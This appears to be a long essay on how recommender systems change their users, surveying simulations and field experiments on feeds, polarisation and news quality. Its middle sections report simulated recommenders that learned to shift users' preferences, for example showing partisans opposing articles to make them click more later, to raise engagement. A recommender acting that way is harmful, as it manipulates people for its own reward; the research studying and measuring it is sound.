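The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who was at fault, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who has a duty to act. An engineer may not be at fault for failing to foresee which weakness the program would find. But the operator chooses the reward and decides what to measure, so it has a duty to find out whether the selector exploits its users. An operator that records only clicks has a poor excuse for not knowing, because it is partly responsible for its own ignorance.

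## How repeated recommendations change the user

Coercion, deception, trading and nudging each steer a single decision. But a recommender selects items for the same user thousands of times, and over time this may change what she believes or wants. Burr and colleagues call a lasting change like this a second-order effect. People learn from experience, as recommenders do. Each recommendation gives the user information, which shapes her beliefs, and some degree of reward, which shapes what she looks for next time. The recommender may be rewarded only for her click and change her as a side effect.

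In the expected-utility formula, a second-order effect can change P, the user's beliefs about what will happen, or U, what she values. If a woman starts clicking on more stories about burglary, she may have come to believe that burglaries are common in her town, or she may have developed a taste for crime stories. Her click log looks the same in both cases. Police figures showing that burglaries are rare could correct the belief but would not affect the taste.

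A feed contains what the selector predicts the user will click, but users tend to treat it as a fair sample of what people think, so their beliefs can drift. According to research cited by Burr and colleagues, people judging a claim consider whether it fits what they already believe, whether it is coherent, whether its source is credible and whether other people accept it. A feed can distort the user's idea of what other people accept. Someone who sees posts from ten neighbours complaining about a hospital, and none from satisfied patients, may conclude that the whole town no longer trusts it.

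Burr and colleagues' main example of a change in what people value is behavioural addiction, in which repeated rewards strengthen the urge to seek more. They conceded in 2018 that there was too little research to say how far this worry applied to social media.

### Negative and positive feedback

In a negative feedback loop, a change sets off a response that reduces it. A person who uses a search engine to answer a question leaves once she has the answer, because she no longer needs to search. In a positive feedback loop, the response increases the original change, whether that change is good or bad. A viewer may finish a video wanting another, and the recommender learns to offer her more like it because she watched it.

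Burr and colleagues give a political example. A user's opinions affect which articles she opens, and the selector then shows her more articles like them. If reading these articles shifts her opinions, she may start to open more extreme ones, and the selector will then show her more of those.

A loop like this does not have to run out of control. Say that a one-point rise in a user's interest in a topic leads the selector to show more of it, which raises her interest by a further *g* points, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total rise is

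1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

With *g* = 0.5, her interest rises by 2 points and settles there. With *g* = 0.9, it rises by 10. It keeps growing only if *g* is 1 or more, and then only until something outside the loop stops it, such as boredom or the need to sleep. Showing that a feedback loop exists is therefore not enough to show that it leads to extremes.

Two popular ideas about online politics depend on positive feedback. In a "filter bubble", a term from a 2011 book by Eli Pariser, the selector mostly shows a user content that agrees with what she has engaged with before. In a "rabbit hole", the content also becomes more extreme over time. A user who keeps getting moderate articles from her own side is in a filter bubble but not in a rabbit hole.

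### Why a selector that plans ahead can gain by changing the user

A recommender can get more clicks by changing a user's taste. In an invented example, it has five rounds with a user and can show her item A or item B in each. She clicks A with probability 0.5 every time. She clicks B with probability 0.3 the first time she sees it, but seeing it once changes her taste, and she clicks it with probability 0.8 from then on.

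| | Round 1 | Each of rounds 2 to 5 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B every time | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

A selector that considers only the next click compares 0.5 with 0.3 and picks A. It faces the same comparison in every later round, so it never shows B. A selector that plans five rounds ahead compares 2.5 expected clicks with 3.5 and picks B. Planning two rounds ahead would be enough, since B then gets 1.1 expected clicks and A gets 1. The calculation would be the same whether B were an introduction to chess or a channel about a conspiracy theory.

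A selector that optimizes only for the next click can still change the user. Most selectors occasionally show an item at random to collect data. If this selector shows B, it will then estimate a higher chance of a click for B than for A, and it will keep showing B. The user changes just as much, even though the selector did not choose B to cause that change.

Recommender systems that plan ahead usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most total reward over a sequence. Researchers have used simulations to study whether such programs would learn to change their users.

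### Simulated selectors that changed their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a program scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Users as a group become more predictable if individual tastes change, or if the feed drives away people whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the program does not act on it, for example because the program optimizes only for immediate reward.

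Researchers tested whether a change in training could reveal a hidden incentive. In each round of a game, a program could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in that round and raised it by a full point in the next. A program that maximises only its current reward should always defect, and the basic version did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now cooperated, even though their own goal still covered only the current round. The outer layer had kept the copies with the best results, including some that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

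Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service in which showing a type of article always raised users' interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Programs with the outer layer became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The additional change in interests appeared only in programs that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Moving programs between environments, so that they could not benefit from their own earlier actions, had worked as a remedy in the game but did not work well here.

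An operator that tests several selectors for a month and keeps the one with the best retention does something similar to the outer layer. It could end up keeping a selector that changes users, even if every selector was designed to predict only the next click.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences could change and who tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made it easier to get high engagement from them. The study compared a recommender that considered only the next choice with one that planned ahead. It scored the items users chose against their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

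| Selector | Engagement, by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The selector that planned ahead got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those that were easiest to satisfy. Judged by their initial preferences, what users ended up choosing had no value to them. The selector with the short horizon shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far. Adding the other two scores to the goal of the selector that planned ahead kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been, but reduced engagement by about 30%.

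Carroll and colleagues also propose a way to predict such changes before an operator releases a new selector. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to simulate how users would respond to selectors they had not encountered. Its estimates were sometimes far from correct, but it ranked the selectors in the right order. With real people, researchers can check such a model's estimates only against what people do, not against their true preferences.

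*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) says that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect users' preferences. In the paper's simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Showing a partisan user an article from the opposing side made that user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

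With left-wing users, the selector used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them keener on left-wing ones. In the second half, it showed them those left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Opposing articles did not have this effect on centrists, and the selector showed them centrist articles instead. It treated partisan users who were not in its training the same way as those who were.

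However, a much simpler program earned about as much. It recommended at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The operator would therefore have lost little by choosing a program that did not tamper, although the learning program learned to tamper each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

### What the simulations leave open

In all three studies, the researchers designed the simulations so that recommendations change users and some of those changes increase the reward. The results show that systems trained with common methods can learn to exploit this, but not how often real services offer the opportunity. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the selector would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice. The assumption behind the political simulation is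 also uncertain, because field experiments that showed people more content from the opposing party have found both increases and decreases in polarisation.

A deployed selector has a harder task because it would have to detect how today's video affects clicks weeks later, among everything else in the user's life. Users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting, and finds conditions under which this makes them better off even though they see less content.

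Pinterest, a service for collecting images and ideas, has nevertheless deployed rewards for long-term engagement and retention, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). One of them rewards recommendations after which people start using the service for things beyond their established interests. In effect, this rewards the system for broadening what users want from Pinterest. Someone who came for furniture and discovered gardening may be delighted, but the tests measured engagement and retention, which would also rise if the new interest did her no good.

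### Feeds in the 2020 US election

Field experiments can test whether changing a feed changes what people believe, but not whether a recommender changes people because that serves its objective. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. They also spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

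*Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related experiments that also found no effect on polarisation. One showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and the other removed some reshared posts. These results count against a simple version of the filter bubble, in which people's views would moderate after a few months of seeing less content they agree with. In experiments on group interaction described in the same review, however, people's opinions became more extreme after they interacted with a like-minded group, and their dislike of the other side fell after they interacted with a mixed one. Interacting with like-minded people may affect opinions more than seeing their posts in a feed.

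Users' own choices also narrow what they see. Burr and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Facebook researchers, which found that the ranking program slightly reduced how much content users saw from the other side of politics, and that users' choice of friends reduced it more.

### Short sessions on an imitation of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, they changed what the site recommended.

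In three of the experiments, each participant saw an opening video and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four others. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the rest, two came from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers asked about participants' opinions a week before the session and right after it.

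The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives who got them chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos than conservatives with a balanced selection, and liberals chose 6 points more. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, only two of the comparisons showed an effect, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. The experiments were large enough to detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and they did detect some effects of the opening video on moderates, so the method could detect persuasion.

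The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" effect by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to their opinions, though almost 90% said they had learned something new.

A 23-minute session is long for a persuasion experiment but very short for detecting a second-order effect. Liu and colleagues can rule out large immediate shifts on these two issues, but they say that months or years of exposure might have an effect, as might recommendations to a small group of susceptible people. Their recommendations also ignored each person's viewing history, which drives the feedback loop on the real site.

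### How people reach extreme channels

The rabbit hole theory also assumes that YouTube recommends more and more extreme videos. Liu and colleagues analysed transcripts of recommended videos and found that, after extreme videos, YouTube recommended slightly more moderate ones. Another team used automated accounts to imitate viewers and found that recommendations became only slightly more extreme.

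Many viewers reach extreme channels without following recommendations. According to Liu and colleagues, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample of Americans and found that people often arrived at videos through links on other websites. Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded what a national sample watched and found that relatively few people viewed extremist channels, and that those who did were usually already subscribers. In a later experiment, automated accounts with an extremist viewing history switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history.

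This evidence fits the view that people with extreme opinions look for extreme videos. But YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, and data collected afterwards cannot show what happened before. A subscription also doesn't rule out the recommender's influence, because a recommendation may have introduced the viewer to the channel. An experiment on X found that feeds affect whom people choose to follow.

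### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

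Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made some of people's opinions more conservative, as one might expect, since the ranked feed promoted conservative posts at the time. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect that came mainly from Republicans and independents. Party identification did not change, and neither did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the opposing one.

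Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

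Using chronological feeds for this comparison also addresses a rival explanation. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that a feed can stay different after an experiment because the selector has gained data about the user, not because she has changed. A selector that rarely shows someone a topic gets little data on whether she likes it. A temporary increase supplies that data, and her feed may then stay closer to a taste she already had. A chronological feed doesn't use a model of the user, so the additional conservative posts must have come from accounts she had chosen to follow.

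The explanation is still incomplete because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on the X feeds of 1,256 Americans over a week in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then moved these posts far down the feeds of some participants and added about eleven a day to the feeds of others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

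The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

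Participants also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but the later survey found no difference in emotions. The change in warmth may be similarly brief, but the researchers did not ask about it again a month later. Reducing hostile posts had no significant effect on the time people spent on X or on how often they liked or reposted. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger experiment with five alternative ways of ranking feeds, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Three of the ten outcomes specified in advance changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences and active time on the platform.

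### Why some experiments found effects and others did not

| Experiment | What changed | Duration | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook or Instagram algorithm off | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Almost none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
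| Gauthier and colleagues | X algorithm on | 7 weeks | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, no change in affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |

Duration does not explain the pattern, because the longest experiment found no effect and one that lasted a week found one. What the researchers changed seems to matter more. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others, so its effects may cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to polarise people. After an algorithm is switched off, users also keep the opinions they formed and the accounts they followed over years of use, so the Meta results are weak evidence that ranked feeds had no influence on people before 2020. Experiments that took people off Facebook altogether also cut them off from those accounts, and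 one in 2018 reduced polarisation.

Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. People rarely change party in seven weeks, but they may not have a firm view of a new criminal investigation. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on less settled opinions of this kind.

Together, the experiments make it likely that feeds can shift some political opinions slightly. They give little support to the claim that recommendations rapidly radicalise large numbers of people. None lasted long enough to test the effects of using the same recommender system for years. A small shift could matter if it kept accumulating, or it could fade if the feedback loop between the user and the recommender is weak.

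### When is a change of preference illegitimate?

Changing someone's preferences is not wrong in itself. A music teacher hopes her pupils will come to enjoy pieces that bored them at first, and item B in the invented example could be such a piece. Changed tastes are harder to assess than changed beliefs, because we can't ask whether a taste is true or whether the person has good evidence for it.

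A strict rule would require a recommender to leave users' preferences unchanged. Carroll and colleagues consider this as a crude standard, but reject a system that tries to keep people the same. Krueger and colleagues likewise do not want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. They often prefer removing a recommender's incentive to change people to giving it an incentive to keep them the same.

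Another standard is how the user would have changed without the recommender's influence. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare her with someone who could take in the whole catalogue and so fully control how her tastes developed. No such person exists, so they use random recommendations as an approximation. This gives an operator something to calculate, but random recommendations approximate that control poorly when the catalogue is full of junk. Education would also fail the test, since most pupils who learn to love string quartets at school would not have done so by themselves. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag harmless changes, and they intend a flag as a reason to investigate rather than proof of harm.

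Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering depends on why the selector made a recommendation. It fits the selector that annoyed left-wing users with right-wing articles to make them click more later. But it also fits a teacher who chooses a piece because of how it will change her pupils, and who would choose differently if it could not change them. The selector seems objectionable because it changed people to increase its own reward, whether or not the change was good for them. The definition also misses accidental harmful changes, as when a selector that only predicts the next click happens to recommend item B.

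One could instead ask the user whether she approves of the change, but her new preferences may produce the approval. Someone who has come to love conspiracy videos may be grateful to the feed that introduced them, though her earlier self might have been horrified. Earlier judgments can also be wrong, as when people dismiss opera and later come to appreciate it. It helps to ask her both before and after the change, and to tell her how it came about. If she would have objected beforehand, and stops approving once she learns that the selector showed her the videos because they would make her easier to please, the change is hard to defend.

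Education also differs from a feed in how openly it changes people. Adults who enrol on a course know that it is meant to change them, and they can read the syllabus and leave. Children often have no choice, but parents and the public can inspect what schools teach and argue about it. Someone who opens an app to check whether the trains are running has not agreed to be changed by its feed, and neither she nor anyone else can read in advance what it will show her.

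## News and social feeds

People follow the news mainly to learn things that are true and that matter to them or to decisions they share in, such as elections. Clicks measure this poorly because readers click before they know what an article contains, and some learn all they wanted from the headline. Ross Dawson's *What Motivates People to Click on News Stories* describes news users who went online only to scan the headlines and were satisfied with that.

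News also benefits people other than the reader. A report on a council's plan to close a hospital ward is worth little to any one reader, whose vote is very unlikely to decide anything, but if thousands of people read it, the council has to defend the plan. Stories can also harm people other than the reader, as when someone enjoys a false one about a religious minority and passes it on. A reader who chooses carefully and gets exactly what she wants may therefore still read less about public affairs than would be good for her town, and neither her clicks nor her satisfaction would show this.

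On social media, news competes with jokes, sport and friends' holiday posts in a single feed. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the platforms' goal as keeping users entertained, so that they use the service more and see more advertisements. A recommender system with that goal does not separately measure whether users are better informed.

### What BBC readers clicked on

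The score that ranked British tabloids above the BBC for the BBC's own readers comes from *What Makes Us Click?*, a 2012 paper by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini. Cristianini later co-wrote the analysis by Burr and colleagues. The scoring program learned from pairs of BBC stories. Editors had picked both stories for the "Top Stories" list, but only one was also among the most clicked. The researchers drew about 85,000 pairs from six weeks of data.

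Their program assigned a weight to every word in the stories' titles and short descriptions, and scored each story by adding up the weights of its words, with rarer words counting for more. It searched for weights that gave the more popular story in each pair the higher score. The models for the six outlets were only moderately accurate, but most still picked the more popular story more than 60% of the time on pairs from months later, compared with 50% for guessing.

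With the BBC model, the BBC itself came 25th of 33 outlets. The *Daily Telegraph* came fourth, behind the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun*, and the *Guardian* came seventh, so tabloids were not the only outlets with high scores. Emotional language seems to be part of the explanation. Across 31 outlets, the average appeal score correlated at 0.68 with the share of adjectives that carried positive or negative sentiment. It did not correlate significantly with how easy the text was to read.

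The result shows that tabloids use more of the kinds of words that got clicks on the BBC's site. Hensinger and colleagues warn that the score concerns why people click on an article, not why they choose an outlet. The model also had no information about pictures or a story's position on the page, both of which affect clicks, and it treated all BBC readers as one group.

The study also offers an indirect comparison between editors and a program that selects for clicks. The BBC's most popular stories scored about as high as the *Mirror*'s top stories, so the BBC published stories with the same appeal, but its editors also gave prominence to many others. When the researchers scored the BBC's sections separately, the editors' top stories had the lowest average, so a program that selects for clicks would have replaced many of them.

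A selector that learns only from clicks would not necessarily have replaced the editors' choices with celebrity gossip, since the BBC's politics section scored higher than its entertainment section. BBC readers may be unusual, however. A later study by the same researchers, *The Appeal of Politics on Online Readers*, found that public affairs content made articles less appealing to 12 of the 14 audiences they modelled. An editor can lead with the budget because voters ought to know about it, but a selector that learns only from clicks can't take that reason into account. The click data also can't show whether the editors' choices left anyone better informed.

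### Twitter's ranked feed compared with the newest posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. For each post, they said which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered a post political, they also rated its leaning and its hostility to the other side.

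The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all posts | +0.12 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
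| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 SD |

In the ranked feed, 62% of the political posts expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts, and its labels led to the same conclusions.

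Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. But participants in one study said they wanted its posts only slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted its political posts less than the newest political posts, even though the ranking program had a detailed record of each user's behaviour. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and participants considered every post in turn instead of scrolling past most of them.

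Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to study which accounts gained from the ranking. To balance the sample politically, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. In the chronological feeds, the ten accounts that reached the most participants included the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, the *Washington Post* and BBC World. None of these five was in the top ten for the ranked feeds, where political commentators such as Jack Posobiec had moved up. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones.

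Right-leaning accounts gained more from ranking than others, even in Democrats' feeds. The difference disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and whether it was verified. This suggests the ranking favoured a style of posting and closeness to the platform's owner rather than a political position itself. For a user who wants to be informed, losing posts from the main news agencies probably matters more than either of these preferences.

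### Is the chronological feed a fair comparison?

A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and news organisations post all day. Some of the difference in anger between the two feeds may therefore come from an unusual number of dry headlines in the chronological feed, in which case the comparison would overstate how much the recommender increases anger.

Other influences work in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X follow accounts the ranked feed has shown them, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. People who post also learn which posts spread and write more of them. Both effects, which Milli and colleagues acknowledge, make the two feeds more alike and so hide part of the selector's influence. Nobody has measured whether they outweigh the effect of frequent posting, so the 0.47 SD figure describes the difference between two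 ways of choosing posts at one moment, not the total effect of ranking on anger on Twitter.

The chronological feed also has a drawback. Efstratiou and colleagues found that it was more politically uniform, in that people mostly saw the same accounts as others on their own side. In the audit, 11% of the political posts in the chronological feed came from the other side, compared with 16% in the ranked one. Someone who wants to know what her opponents think would learn more from the ranked feed, although much of what she saw there would be hostile.

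### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. A post scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. Each user's new feed contained the ten highest-scoring posts of the roughly twenty they had rated, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, fewer partisan posts and less hostility between the two sides.

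Users might find this feed more pleasant, but it would not give them a more accurate picture of their political opponents. Partisan posts became rarer almost entirely because users had rejected posts from the other side. Hostility fell because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents were about as common as before.

This result complicates the idea that considered judgements are less biased than quick reactions. In the Facebook audits by Agan and colleagues, the program that learned from slower decisions showed no detectable bias by race or religion. With politics, people seem to favour their own side even when they are asked to reflect. Some may have good reasons, since posts from the other side are often abusive. In the Twitter study, the researchers could choose from only about twenty posts, half of which the platform had selected for engagement, so there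 may have been few civil posts by opponents. When they broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, the feed contained much less of it and did not increase users' exposure to their own side.

### Users' values and the posts they reply to

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked a broader question about the same service, by then called X. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users how important 19 basic values were to them. The values, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, include tradition, the security of society, caring for others and protecting nature. A language model trained on human judgements estimated which values each post expressed. For each user, the researchers then examined all recent posts from followed accounts and measured which values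 made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

They compared rankings of the 19 values using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Users' own values compared with the values in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that the ranked feed promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
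| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the selector tended to promote the posts that fitted those values least. It promoted posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. The average correlation between users' values and those in promoted posts was −0.15, a weak negative relationship. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported for Democrats but not for Republicans.

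Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post about border security may get more posts on the subject, argue with those too, and end up with a feed full of posts she objects to.

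The explanation is plausible but untested. The data on participants' own behavior covers 149 people and 961 actions, of which only about 65 were replies. Stanford's summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the data when it describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, went mostly to posts that matched users' values.

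X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since supported the explanation. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that predicted replies had been the largest reason people saw "ragebait", posts designed to provoke them. Bier said that in July 2026 X multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the harm came less from counting replies than from giving arguments with strangers the same weight as conversations with friends. The study's figures describe the feed of 2024, and X's selector may now behave differently.

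### Do people flatter themselves in surveys?

Both studies depend on what people say about themselves, and people may say that they want sober reporting or care about nature because it sounds good. This is a more serious problem for the study of values, because the values that X's selector demoted, such as caring and dependability, are the ones people have most reason to exaggerate. If everyone overstated them, a feed could appear to conflict with users' values without conflicting with what they really care about.

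But the survey answers also matched the values of the accounts people followed and of the posts they liked and reposted, which would be unlikely if the answers were only for show. However, others can see whom people follow and what they repost, so people may choose those to make a good impression too. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that feeds ranked by the values people chose for themselves differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds, but this finding also relies on what people say they value.

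Participants in the Twitter audit do not seem to have answered in ways meant to make themselves look good. If they had wanted to seem open-minded, they would have asked for more posts from the other side, but they asked for fewer. They may also have grown tired, since each person answered several questions about some twenty posts. But because the order was random, tiredness would have affected answers about both feeds about equally, and would more likely have hidden a difference than created one.

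Researchers can also ask people to choose news for someone else, which gives them less reason to flatter themselves. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a news feed for an invented person. All of them had said they wanted high-quality news but had engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. They chose more reliable sources than those in a feed designed for engagement, and considered the result more satisfying. They balanced accuracy and diversity against what the invented person would find relevant and entertaining.

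Participants might still have wanted to impress the interviewer, and 20 people are too few to represent young Americans. Kim and colleagues also interviewed only people whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences. But they excluded just four of about 38 otherwise eligible people for showing no such gap, so the gap was common at least among those who signed up.

### Lower-quality news on seven platforms

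Evidence that doesn't rely on surveys supports the same conclusion. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, collected almost 11 million posts that linked to news sites from users of X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Most of the posts were from January 2024. The researchers measured quality using ratings of 11,520 sites that combined the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user, so the results can't be due to sharers of poor sources having more followers or writing catchier posts.

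Posts that linked to the lowest-quality sites received about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's posts that linked to the highest-quality sites. Conservative news got more engagement on conservative platforms and liberal news on liberal ones, but lower-quality news got more engagement than higher-quality news on all seven platforms.

The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so a selector can't be the whole explanation. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that people may prefer content that is new, negative or moralising. If so, the proxy itself would be flawed. Even a selector that predicted likes and reshares perfectly would slightly favour worse sources, because it would learn from people who react to them more.

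People still share links to good news sources on social media far more often than links to bad ones, and the good sources get much more engagement in total. The 7% gap comes more from weak engagement with well-known outlets, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually high engagement with the worst sites. Paywalls do not explain the weak engagement. Followers may have already seen the big stories elsewhere and have no reason to react again. If so, few likes would not mean that they value the reporting less.

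On X, the only platform with data on views, lower-quality links also got more views, but this relation was a fifth as strong as the one for engagement. X's selector evidently did not turn all the extra engagement into more views. The study rates whole sites, not individual articles, and leaves out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, where many more people get their news.

### When personalisation helps readers

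A recommender system can also learn from a better signal than engagement. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations personalised to what people actually wanted to read with recommendations personalised to what they ideally wanted to read. For example, a person might actually want a sensational opinion piece but ideally want an even-handed report.

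People were more likely to choose articles that matched their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But they felt better off, and felt their time was better spent, with articles that matched their ideal preferences. They also found those recommendations more helpful and were more inclined to believe that the company had their interests at heart. An operator that looked only at clicks, or even at enjoyment, would have picked the program that left readers feeling less well off.

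That choice might have hurt the publisher too, because readers were more willing to pay for the service based on their ideal preferences and to use it again. This matters to a newspaper that depends on subscriptions. One that sells advertising by the page view would notice the lost clicks first, and could discover the readers' goodwill only by waiting to see whether they came back.

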